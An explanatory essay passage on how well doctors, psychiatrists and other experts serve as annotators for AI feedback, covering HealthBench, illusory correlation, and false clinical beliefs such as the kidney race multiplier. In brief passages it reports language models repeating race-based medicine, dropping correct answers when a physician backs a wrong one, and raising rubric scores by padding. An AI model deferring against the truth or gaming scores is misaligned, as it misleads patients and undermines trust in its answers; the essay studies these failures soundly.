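| Evaluator's experience | Preferred the physicians' answer | Found factual errors in chatbot's answer | Found factual errors in physicians' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98.6% | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| 4 years | 97.1% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| 23 years | 100% | 55.7% | 17.1% |

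These evaluators clearly didn't favor answers for being longer. Some of the chatbot's mistakes were obvious to anyone with pharmacological training. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative. A layperson could look up either drug but would first need a reason to doubt a fluent answer.

The evaluators agreed almost perfectly about which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed much less about which answers contained factual errors (0.49). The specialist found the most errors, but the first-year resident reported more in the chatbot's answers than the colleague with four years' experience did. Evaluators sometimes counted missing information as an error, which may explain part of the difference. Preference ratings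 alone would not have revealed the disagreement about errors.

The evaluators also recognised the chatbot's answer in at least 69 of the 70 pairs, although the researchers had removed obvious clues. The evaluators' loyalty to their profession or distrust of AI could therefore have added to the physicians' lead, but is unlikely to explain the whole result, given mistakes like the one about insulin. ChatGPT 3.5 is also long out of date, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. The study still shows doctors rejecting long, fluent answers when the content is plainly wrong, but not what they do when the error is subtle or when they believe it themselves.

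### Criteria that physicians write in advance

A developer can also ask doctors to say what a good answer should contain before they see any answers. OpenAI did this for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that it released in 2025. The 262 physicians who worked on it had practised in 60 countries between them. For each conversation, they wrote criteria describing things that an answer should include or avoid, and gave each a value between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, then decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is

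score = (points earned) / (total positive points available).

OpenAI also wrote 34 general "consensus criteria" for especially important behaviour, such as telling someone with an emergency to get help. It attached a criterion to a conversation only when most of the physicians who reviewed the conversation agreed that it applied.

To test GPT-4.1 as the automatic grader, OpenAI asked physicians whether answers met the consensus criteria and compared their verdicts with the model's. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on a measure where perfect agreement is 1 and random guessing gets about 0.5. It matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did in five of the benchmark's seven themes. This also means that doctors often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion that their colleagues had approved.

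Average scores can hide serious failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models, reports that HealthBench scores fell by about a third when OpenAI measured worst-case performance, and that models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

Developers can use criteria like these as rewards in training, which changes how a doctor's mistake spreads. In 1980, a physician might have written a criterion that gave 5 points for telling ulcer patients that stress was the cause. If the positive criteria for that conversation added up to 20 points, the grader would add 0.25 to the reward for every answer that blamed stress. A preference label usually passes on such a belief less directly. If both answers blame stress, the label carries no information about that claim, and if only one does, the annotator may choose between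 them for other reasons.

A general criterion can do more damage than one written for a single conversation, because it affects every conversation of its kind. Criteria can also bring back the preference for longer answers, because most ways of earning points involve adding something. Unless other criteria penalise padding, a model can raise its score by mentioning everything a physician might have listed.

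Written criteria show other people how answers are judged, whereas a preference label records that answer A beat answer B but not why. An auditor can find every criterion that mentions ulcers, check each against new research and correct any that are wrong. The developer can then rescore all the old answers without hiring anyone to rate them again.

But an audit only catches mistakes that the auditors recognise. As with GPQA's checks by other specialists, consensus among physicians removes eccentric criteria but leaves those that express false medical beliefs common in the profession.

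### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Some medical questions have no consensus answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers about mental health. The answers came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which each responded to the same 90 invented user messages. The messages covered ten risks, such as a model encouraging suicidal thoughts, going along with delusions or scolding someone for ADHD symptoms. The psychiatrists practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then independently rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

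Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from inconsistency. The correlation ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly the model explained its limits) to 0.30 for active listening. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor.

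Averaging more raters would make the numbers more stable. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

For boundaries, the average rating from three psychiatrists has a reliability of only 0.22. It would take 32 similar psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which the same rule of thumb counts as excellent. Even then, the average could be stable without matching any psychiatrist's opinion.

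Interviews suggested that the three had different ideas of good care. In the table, higher ratings are better, and a 5 for severity of harm means the rater foresaw no harm.

| Psychiatrist | Main concern | Boundaries | Empathy | Severity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the answer could hurt someone | 3.82 | 4.19 | 4.32 |
| B | Whether the person would keep talking and seek help | 3.54 | 3.65 | 3.94 |
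| C | Whether the answer suited the person's culture and circumstances | 2.13 | 2.94 | 4.73 |

Psychiatrist A tended to pass answers that avoided active harm. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat and not come back. Psychiatrist C wanted the model to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional, since it could know so little about their lives. Of the 170 answers that A rated 4 for boundaries, C rated 163 as 2. Those two ratings average to 3, which the scale defines as a partial disclaimer in a slightly bossy answer, a description neither psychiatrist had chosen.

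Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects legitimate clinical philosophies, and that more discussion would only push one psychiatrist to give up a defensible view. But part of the disagreement about boundaries may have been over how to read the scale, which would explain those ratings at least as well. Under the written scale, an answer needed a clear statement of the model's role to get a 4. C seems to have applied that wording strictly, whereas A accepted answers that made no claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

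The paper treats C's high harm ratings as a sign that C saw the answers as especially dangerous, but on the published scale a higher rating means less harm. If C followed the scale, C considered the answers safer than the other two psychiatrists did and still found them inadequate in other ways. Because the study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, and no repeat ratings to show how consistent each person was, we can't tell whether a psychiatrist's ratings reflect a clinical philosophy or a personal habit.

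More precise questions might remove some of the disagreement. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts rated 200 supportive conversations. The experts agreed with each other more than crowd workers did, but their agreement depended on the question. Their weighted kappa, a measure similar to the intraclass correlation, was 0.77 for whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.43 for whether it showed understanding by paraphrasing. Psychiatrists could answer separately whether a model said it was an AI and whether it recommended professional care. They would probably agree on both facts, but could still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

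Jafari and colleagues report the most disagreement on suicide and self-harm. Ratings of answers about suicidal thoughts differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Ratings of answers about hallucinations differed slightly more, by 0.602, so the disagreement extends to psychosis. Each category had only 36 answers, and the statistical test compared two categories near opposite ends of a list of ten, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Still, a bad answer about suicide could lead to a death, and the three psychiatrists' ratings did not give a developer a common standard for judging such answers.

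### Disagreement that shows and error that doesn't

A developer can identify this kind of disagreement and keep it in the data. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start and storing it with each rating. A crisis line could then give more weight to the psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. The developer of a general chatbot has a harder choice, because they don't know whether the next user will be curious or in danger. Jafari and colleagues also suggest sending the most disputed answers to a person for review or making the system more cautious on those topics.

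None of these measures would catch an error that all three psychiatrists shared. If they held the same false belief, they would give similar ratings, and the answer would never go to review. All three trained in the United States, so they could share a mistake common in American psychiatric training. Recording their different outlooks wouldn't reveal it, because the mistake could pass for a point on which those outlooks agree.

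A shared error can raise the measured reliability of ratings. Suppose a set of ratings has a variance of 1, with 0.30 coming from real differences between answers and 0.70 from inconsistency and differences between raters. Its reliability is 0.30. Now suppose every rater wrongly believes that some useless piece of advice helps patients, and adds a point to the half of the answers that contain it. If those answers are otherwise no better or worse than the rest, this adds 0.25 to the variance between answers. Reliability rises to (0.30 + 0.25) / 1.25, or 0.44, which is fair instead of poor by the rule of thumb.

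## The Draw-a-Person test: clinicians who saw what students saw

In the 1960s, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman documented false beliefs that most clinicians shared about the Draw-a-Person test, which Karen Machover had published in 1949. In this test, a clinician asks a patient to draw a person and infers the patient's personality from the drawing. The theory is that people put something of themselves into a drawing when nobody tells them what it should look like. *Test results are what you think they are* (Chapman and Chapman, 1982) cites a survey that found this test and the Rorschach inkblot test to be the two most widely used psychological tests.

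For their 1967 study, the Chapmans first asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing went with which symptoms and traits. The clinicians largely agreed. *Illusory Correlation*, by Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, reports that 91% said unusual eyes pointed to suspiciousness, and 82% linked a large or emphasized head to intelligence. Manuals for the test taught similar links, although many earlier studies of patients had failed to find them.

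The Chapmans then showed drawings to students who did not know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who had supposedly drawn it, for instance that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The statements covered six symptoms from the clinicians' survey, and the Chapmans paired them with the drawings at random, so that no feature went with any symptom. Afterwards, the students said they had noticed the same links the clinicians had reported, such as suspicious men drawing unusual eyes and men who worried about their manliness drawing broad shoulders.

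In *The Clinician as Subject*, Ruscio describes a version of the study in which participants still linked suspiciousness with drawing large or exaggerated eyes, even though suspicious people were less likely than others to draw them.

In 1969, the Chapmans got the same result with the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in inkblots. They asked clinicians which answers they saw as signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatrists then classified as a mental disorder. The overwhelming majority named answers such as feminine clothing or parts of the body. Students who read inkblot answers paired with unrelated statements about personality reported the same signs.

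The students had never treated a patient, so people can acquire these beliefs without clinical experience. The clinicians may have picked them up from manuals instead, but either way their training had not removed an error that untrained people also make. Laypeople and the field as a whole shared the false belief about the eye sign, so a developer who replaced students with clinicians would not reduce that error.

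### How experience can strengthen a false link

The Chapmans called this error illusory correlation, which means seeing a link between two kinds of event that are unrelated, less closely related than they seem, or related in the opposite direction. In an invented example, a clinician tests 200 patients, 40 of whom are suspicious.

| Patients | Drew unusual eyes | Drew ordinary eyes | Share with unusual eyes |
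|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| Not suspicious | 48 | 112 | 30% |

Unusual eyes are equally common in both groups, so they provide no information about suspiciousness. A clinician needs all four numbers to see this, but Watts and colleagues note that people attend too much to the first, the number of cases where both things occur. The clinician remembers the 12 suspicious patients who drew unusual eyes and easily forgets the 112 unsuspicious patients who drew ordinary ones.

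Clinicians notice eyes rather than feet or buttons because people already associate suspicion with watching. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) describes several ways such an association could bias what people learn from cases. People look for the link they expect and miss others. The association also affects how they interpret ambiguous details, such as whether a pair of eyes is unusual. They may then give more weight to the cases that fit, and remember them better.

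Imperfect memory alone can create a false link. If the clinician remembers all 12 suspicious patients who drew unusual eyes but only half of the patients in each of the other three cells, then 12 of the 26 remembered suspicious patients, or 46%, drew unusual eyes. Among the remembered patients who were not suspicious, the share is still 30%.

More practice does not correct this. After 400 patients, the clinician would remember the same 46% and 30%, but from twice as many cases. On a chi-squared test, the difference would not be statistically significant after 200 patients, but it would be after 400. An honest clinician who relied on memory would therefore have good reason to feel more confident each year.

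Specialists have a further problem, because they may never see patients without the disorder they treat, who make up half of the table. Ruscio gives the example of a clinician who treats multiple personality disorder, now called dissociative identity disorder, and often hears about childhood abuse. Abuse is also common among patients with other diagnoses, but the specialist doesn't see them and can't compare the rates.

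### Agreement about handwriting

King and Koehler tested the same effect with graphology, the practice of judging personality from handwriting. Participants who knew nothing about it studied 40 handwriting samples, each paired with a personality profile. In the first experiment the pairing was random, yet people's estimates leaned towards the links graphologists claim, such as the one between large handwriting and egotism. In the second, the researchers built in correlations of about 0.98, in the direction graphologists claim for some participants and in the opposite direction for others. Estimates still leaned towards the graphologists' claims after King and Koehler accounted for the real correlations.

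They also cite a review of more than 200 graphology studies, which found much more agreement than accuracy. When graphologists interpreted the same handwriting, their conclusions correlated with each other at 0.42, compared with 0.30 for untrained people. But when the writers had all copied the same text, so that its content revealed nothing about them, graphologists' inferences correlated with the writers' actual personalities at only about 0.12, and weak studies may have inflated even that figure. In a separate analysis of 17 studies, graphologists predicted job performance no better than non-graphologists did. Learning graphology seems to make raters more consistent without making them more accurate, and a developer who checked only inter-rater agreement would mistake this for an improvement.

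### Students who had taken the course

The Chapmans gave clinicians and students different tasks, so their results can't show whether training makes the error worse. Watts and colleagues describe a study by Dowling and Graham (1976) that gave both groups the same task. It used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire whose ten clinical scales had names like "Depression" and "Psychopathic deviate".

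One group were graduate students who had completed a course on the inventory, and the other were undergraduates who received a short introduction with the scales' names but no descriptions. Both groups studied items that paired a scale with two statements about behaviour, such as "often complains about his health" or "sleeps whenever possible". No statement appeared more often with one scale than with another. Afterwards, the students said which scale had appeared most often with each of the ten statements.

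The undergraduates reported a link for six of the ten statements and the graduate students for nine. The difference is small, and a group that gives more uniform answers will reach statistical significance more often. The graduate students may also have answered partly from what they had learned. Patients who score high on the inventory's hypochondria scale probably complain about their health more than others, so a link that was absent from the items could still exist in real patients.

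Even so, the graduate students misreported the evidence in front of them. An annotator can make the same mistake when a model's answer describes a study with a surprising result. An annotator who knows what such studies usually find may mark the answer wrong without reading the study closely, whereas someone with no expectations might accept the result as written.

### What training and experience improve

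Research on clinical judgment as a whole shows more benefit from training than these experiments do. The psychologist Howard Garb reviewed it in 1989 and again in a 1998 book covering more than 1,000 studies. He found that training in mental health tends to make judgments more accurate but further experience usually doesn't. Clinicians did well when they used good information and kept to judgments that the evidence could support. Standard sets of neuropsychological tests, for instance, helped them detect brain impairment. They did worse at explaining why a patient had become ill. Psychiatrists agreed well on diagnoses in trials where they applied the official criteria, but clinicians often don't follow those criteria closely in ordinary practice.

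*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians to measure how educational or practical experience affected accuracy. It found a small but reliable benefit of d = 0.12, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time. Spengler and colleagues describe the benefit as almost a 13% increase in accuracy. By a common conversion, an effect of this size corresponds to a rise in the success rate from 47% to 53%, which is 13% in relative terms but only six percentage points.

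A follow-up, *Experience in Clinical Judgment*, covered 6,685 clinicians in studies from 1997 to 2010 and found d = 0.16 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). Changes in psychologists' university training had apparently made little difference.

Many of the studies behind these averages compared clinicians with other clinicians, but developers are most concerned with replacing crowd workers with clinicians, which is a bigger change than replacing junior clinicians with senior ones. One of the largest effects that Spengler and colleagues found, d = 1.71, came from a 1988 study that compared people with no clinical experience with people who had a lot. With an effect that large, an experienced person would be more accurate than an inexperienced one about 89% of the time. A single study chosen for its large effect is likely to overstate the benefit of experience, but the result fits Garb's conclusion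 that people gain most from their initial training.

*Expertise in Clinical Psychology*, a study of how therapists assess cases, found a similar pattern. Advanced students recognized a patient's major depression but failed to diagnose and plan adequately for the patient's borderline personality disorder and addiction. Trainee therapists did best. Some experienced therapists handled the case almost perfectly, while others got the diagnosis wrong or proposed a treatment that didn't fit the case description.

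In medicine, long experience may even be associated with worse performance. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) systematically reviewed studies of doctors' knowledge and quality of care, and found only one (2%) in which performance improved on every measure with more years in practice. They concluded that doctors who had practised longer might be at risk of giving lower-quality care. These doctors also trained longer ago, so the cause may be outdated knowledge rather than an effect of practice on judgment. The distinction matters little to a developer, because a label based on outdated knowledge is still wrong.

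Lack of feedback may explain why practice helps so little. Wilcox, Schroeder and Drefs (2023), in *Clinical Reasoning*, note that clinicians often don't know which skills they lack unless someone tells them specifically. They describe a study of psychological assessment in which more and less experienced practitioners took similar approaches, and neither group changed its working hypothesis after reading four or five further categories of information.

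Experts' confidence is a weak guide to whether they are right. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a small association between confidence and accuracy. A developer who gave more weight to confident labels would gain little. Dawes (1989), in *Experience and validity of clinical judgment*, noted that mental health experts often defend their judgments by citing "years of experience", and called the link between experience and accuracy itself an illusory correlation. Spengler and colleagues' results suggest that the link is real but much weaker than clinicians believe.

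### Remembering details that were not there

Training also changes what people remember of a case. Webb, Keeley and Eakin (2016), in *Are Clinicians Better Than Lay Judges at Recalling Case Details?*, asked 41 board-certified psychologists and 156 undergraduates to read three case descriptions and recall the details. One case was simple, one was complex but coherent, and one was complex and incoherent. The psychologists recalled more overall, but for the incoherent case they also recalled more details that were not in the description.

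Webb and colleagues attribute these false memories to schemas, the mental outlines that experts use to organize information. A psychologist who knows which symptoms usually occur together may fill in a missing one. In an earlier account of the work, *Are Clinicians Better At Conceptualizing And Recalling Case Details?*, Webb (2013) notes that the false details were specific symptoms. The psychologists averaged 55 years old and the students 19, but an effect of age should have appeared in all three cases.

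A doctor who reads a long medical conversation and then rates a model's reply might remember a symptom the patient never mentioned and reward a reply that assumes it. A lay rater would be less likely to invent the symptom but would remember less of what the patient did say. Both problems would be less likely if raters had to highlight the sentence that supports each judgment, much as translators highlight the words they consider wrong.

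### Regular cues and prompt feedback

In 2009, two psychologists who had built their careers on opposite views of experts tried to work out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied skilled professionals such as firefighters and intensive-care nurses. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, found that they agreed on two conditions:

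- The situation must offer regular cues, meaning signs that have a stable relationship with what the expert is trying to judge.
- The expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses in one neonatal unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it, using some signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and they soon learned from the baby's condition whether they were right. The Draw-a-Person test met neither condition. The eyes in a drawing did not indicate suspiciousness, and clinicians rarely found out for sure whether a patient was as suspicious as they had thought.

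Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which gave them the disease he predicted. Agreement among colleagues could mislead similarly, since a clinician who mentions suspicious eyes at a case conference will hear others confirm the idea.

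Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Physicists, mathematicians, accountants, test pilots and livestock judges did well. Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, stockbrokers, court judges and college admissions officers did poorly. Physicians and nurses appeared on both lists, because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is typical, and that professionals often can't tell where their skill ends. A job title is therefore too coarse for choosing annotators, and a developer needs to ask whether a doctor, for example, has had useful feedback on the particular kind of judgment the task requires.

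The table applies the two conditions to several annotation tasks. The entries are predictions.

| What the annotator judges | Regular cues? | Prompt, clear feedback? | Likely gain from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a piece of code has a common bug | Yes | Yes, when it runs | Large |
| Whether a translation changes the meaning | Yes, in the source text | Sometimes, from editors and clients | Fairly large |
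| Whether symptoms need emergency care | Often | Yes, if the doctor learns the diagnosis | Large for doctors who follow up |
| Whether a legal argument would persuade a court | Some | Late, and only for the argument used | Moderate |
| Whether a reply will help a distressed person in the long run | Weak | Rarely | Small |
| Whether a share price will rise | Almost none | Yes, but mostly noise | Very small |

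These predictions are consistent with the translation results, in which professionals found more errors than untrained bilinguals did. They are also consistent with the poor agreement among the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers about mental health, although disagreement alone does not show that any of them was wrong.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuitive judgments, which people make without deliberate analysis. An annotator with enough time can also look things up, run a calculation or test the code. Experts can also rely on feedback that other people collected. For example, a doctor can learn that antibiotics don't cure colds from controlled trials, which fill all four cells of the table by comparing patients who took the drugs with patients who didn't. Experts can therefore be accurate on questions that good research has settled, even without any useful feedback from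 their own practice. But they have little protection against illusory correlation where no such research exists, or where their profession ignores it, as it did with the Draw-a-Person test.

The error rates in the Chapmans' studies do not apply to most AI feedback. Their clinicians judged people's personalities from test signs that research did not support, and they could not check their answers against a source. A chemist who marks a reaction as impossible, or a lawyer who notices an invented court case, does a different kind of work. The studies are more relevant when a developer asks experts to infer something about a person from text, such as whether a chatbot user is suicidal, lying or under 18. Psychologists may agree that a phrase is a warning sign because they remember patients who used it before a crisis. To find out whether they are right, the developer would also need to count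 the people who used the phrase but were safe, and those who were in danger but never used it.

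## False beliefs shared by doctors, therapists and teachers

The clinicians in the Chapmans' studies relied on a test that research did not support. Most of medicine has a firmer scientific basis, but doctors in training share some false beliefs with the public, including several about race. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) gave laypeople and medical trainees the same statements and found that such beliefs were less common among people with medical training but persisted.

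The survey had 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of them false. Participants rated each on a six-point scale from "definitely untrue" to "definitely true", and Hoffman and colleagues counted a rating of "possibly true" or higher as endorsement. The lay sample was 92 white Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The medical sample was 222 white Americans: 194 students in their first three years at a large public university, and 28 residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty.

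| False statement | Laypeople | First-year students | Second-year | Third-year | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people's skin is thicker | 58% | 40% | 42% | 22% | 25% |
| Black people's blood coagulates more quickly | 39% | 29% | 17% | 3% | 4% |
| Black people age more slowly | 23% | 21% | 28% | 12% | 14% |
| Black people's nerve endings are less sensitive | 20% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 4% |
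| Average for all 11 false statements | 22% | 15% | 16% | 5% | 7% |

About 73% of laypeople and 50% of trainees endorsed at least one false statement. The 50% figure includes trainees who called just one statement "possibly true" and rejected the other ten. For training a reward model, the share who endorse each statement matters more than the share who endorse at least one, and no false statement had majority support in any of the medical groups. If third-year students or residents decided by majority vote, they would therefore usually reject all the false statements, while laypeople would usually accept the claim about thicker skin.

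Medical training probably explains only part of the difference. First-year students already endorsed fewer false statements than laypeople did, perhaps because of their earlier education. The survey also compared different people in each year, so it can't show whether individuals changed their beliefs.

Among second-year students, 78% agreed that Black people have denser, stronger bones, compared with 25% of first-year students and 39% of laypeople. Hoffman and colleagues classed this statement as true but warned that research on it was mixed. If the second-year students had learned it in lectures as a simple fact, their teachers had presented it with more certainty than the evidence supported.

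### Pain ratings and treatment

Hoffman and colleagues also gave each trainee two short cases, a broken ankle and a kidney stone. The notes described one patient as Black and the other as white. Trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a drug. The researchers counted a narcotic painkiller as the right choice because most of the ten experienced physicians they consulted would have prescribed one, in line with World Health Organization guidelines.

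Trainees whose belief in the false statements was one standard deviation above average rated the Black patient's pain 0.45 points lower than the white patient's. They were also 15 percentage points less likely to choose the right treatment for the Black patient. Trainees one standard deviation below average rated the Black patient's pain 0.48 points higher, with no significant difference in treatment.

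These opposite patterns cancelled out. The sociologist David Weakliem reanalysed the data and found average pain ratings of 7.622 for Black patients and 7.626 for white patients, according to the statistician Andrew Gelman's *It's the usual story. PNAS, New York Times, researcher degrees of freedom* (2021). Most trainees recommended equally strong drugs for both patients, while 40 recommended a stronger one for the white patient and 28 for the Black patient, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment therefore doesn't show that trainees as a group underrated Black patients' pain. Practising physicians may underrate it, however. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients, compared with the patients' own reports.

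The link between false beliefs and biased ratings is also uncertain. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated Hoffman's lay experiment with 503 people. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed (*Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*). Participants weren't chosen for medical training, so the replication doesn't test the result for trainees. It also targeted the link with pain ratings, so its failure doesn't cast doubt on how many people endorsed each statement.

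Recruiting a more ethnically diverse group of trainees would probably not have removed the false beliefs. *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment* (Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) analysed the answers of 111 non-white trainees from the same survey. These trainees endorsed the false statements about as often as white trainees did, and 42% of them agreed that Black people have thicker skin, compared with 34% of white trainees. But the paper found no link between these trainees' beliefs and their pain ratings or treatment. People can evidently hold a false belief without applying it to a patient, so a survey of their beliefs can't predict exactly how they would label medical answers.

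### A race multiplier in the kidney formula

Students can drop a false belief as they learn more, but doctors have a harder time ignoring an assumption that a laboratory has built into its test results, as happened with kidney function.

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring this directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly, but muscular people have more of it even when their kidneys are healthy. A formula that didn't account for this would underestimate their kidney function.

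In *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023) trace the race multiplier to a 1999 formula. Its developers had directly measured the kidney function of 1,628 patients. Black patients had higher filtration rates than white patients with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the developers multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.21. To support this, they cited studies reporting greater average muscle mass in Black people, but according to Mohottige and colleagues, those studies used unrepresentative samples and measured muscle poorly. The staff who collected the formula's data had also assigned patients' ethnicity by skin colour.

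A 2009 formula, based on more patients, reduced the multiplier to 1.159. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it gives

estimated filtration rate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black.

If two 60-year-old men, one white and one Black, both have a creatinine of 3.5, the formula gives 17.9 for the white man and 20.8 (17.9 × 1.159) for the Black man. International guidelines recommend putting patients on the waiting list for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so the white man would qualify, but the Black man would have to wait until his kidneys got worse. Doctors who relied on the formula would have agreed with each other about this even if the multiplier was wrong for him.

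In 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a joint task force on the use of race. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that it recommended every US laboratory switch immediately to a new formula without race. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* dates the recommendation to September 2021. The new formula gives both men in the example 19.2, so both would qualify for the waiting list.

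### Arguments for and against the multiplier

Mohottige and colleagues argue that race is a social category and a poor substitute for muscle mass, which varies widely among people who identify as Black. They also note that formulas with the multiplier performed badly in several African countries and overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African descent living in Europe. Black Americans develop kidney failure two to four times as often as white Americans, so a formula that makes their kidneys look healthier could delay care for people at high risk.

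*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) gives the best-developed defence of the multiplier. Williams stresses that the developers derived it from measured kidney function and mentioned muscle mass only as an explanation for it. He argues that if including race makes the estimate more accurate on average, it doesn't matter statistically whether race is biological or social. He attributes the multiplier's poor results in Africa to people there having less muscle on average than Black Americans.

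Williams also compares the average errors of the 2009 and 2021 formulas. A positive error means the formula makes the kidneys look healthier than they are.

| Patients | Average error, 2009 formula with race | Average error, 2021 formula without race |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +3.7 | −3.6 |
| Not Black | +0.5 | +3.9 |

The new formula's average error for Black patients is about as large as the old one's but in the opposite direction, and its error for everyone else is larger than before. Williams cites a projection that the change would remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults and give one to 434,000 Black adults. He prefers separate formulas for Black and non-Black patients.

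These errors are a real drawback of removing race, but they don't show that the multiplier was right for any particular patient. It could give a misleading result for both a muscular white man and a thin Black man. A better solution would be to measure the traits that race was used to estimate. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* reports that, in one American group of patients, adding body measurements to the formula reduced the error associated with ethnicity from 20% to 3.3%. This supports Williams' view that the original difference was partly physical, and his opponents' view that race was a crude way to correct for it.

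The multiplier was therefore only partly a false belief. Its developers had observed a real average difference in their American patients, but doctors then applied the multiplier to every Black patient, with an explanation that rested on weak evidence. An annotator's label could mix fact and weakly supported belief in the same way. A kidney specialist following the guidelines would have marked down a chatbot answer for leaving out the multiplier in 2015, but would mark one down for including it today. A developer who reuses medical labels needs to know when the annotators wrote them and which guideline they were following.

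### The same claims in language models

Language models have repeated some of these claims. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye and colleagues asked four models nine questions, five times each. The questions covered topics such as kidney function, lung capacity and skin thickness, and some were based on misconceptions that earlier researchers had found among medical trainees. All four models, including GPT-4, gave some answers that endorsed race-based medicine. They did not do so every time, so asking a question only once could have missed the problem.

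Those models are several generations old, and their failures are not evidence about current ones. The failures also don't show that expert feedback was to blame. The more likely source of the claim is the text a model learns from before any human rates its answers, which includes two decades of papers, textbooks and online calculators that used the kidney multiplier. To find out whether feedback contributed, researchers would have to test a model on the same questions before and after feedback training. If it repeated the claim equally often both times, the annotators would have failed to correct the error but would not have introduced it.

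A false claim can also enter a conversation through the user. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 small and medium-sized models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, they added one line saying who thought a certain answer was right. On medical exam questions from MedQA, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.3% without this line. Its score fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, by 9.3 points when a chief resident did, and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. The last drop left the score at 18.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

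Mammen and colleagues tested how a model responds to a line in the prompt saying that a physician backs a particular answer. When the physician backed the right answer, the model's score rose to 92.4%. When the physician backed a wrong one, the model often abandoned a correct answer, even though the line gave no reasons. Trusting a physician more than a first-year student is usually sensible, but if larger models behave the same way, they may confirm a doctor's outdated advice when a patient repeats it. The study used arbitrary wrong answers instead of beliefs common among doctors, and it tested the effect of a prompt, not of training on experts' ratings.

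### Repressed memories

Most medical trainees rejected each of Hoffman's false statements, but in some other professions a large majority accept a claim that researchers reject. *Beliefs About Children’s Memory and Child Investigative Interviewing Practices* (Erens, Otgaar and colleagues, 2020) surveyed just over 150 people at Safe Home, the Dutch service that investigates reports of child abuse. About 84% agreed that traumatic memories are often repressed because they are painful, and 74% agreed that certain therapeutic techniques can accurately retrieve repressed memories, though both beliefs conflict with current memory research. An investigator who holds them might take a child's sleeping problems as a sign of hidden abuse, even when an interview found little evidence of it.

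Further education made a difference to only one of these beliefs. Among the social workers, who had no master's degree, 88% agreed that people often repress traumatic memories, compared with 67% of their supervisors, who were behavioural scientists with master's degrees in psychology. But 75% of the social workers and 77% of the behavioural scientists believed that such memories can be retrieved accurately. Only 11 medical doctors took part, and one of them rejected the claim about repression.

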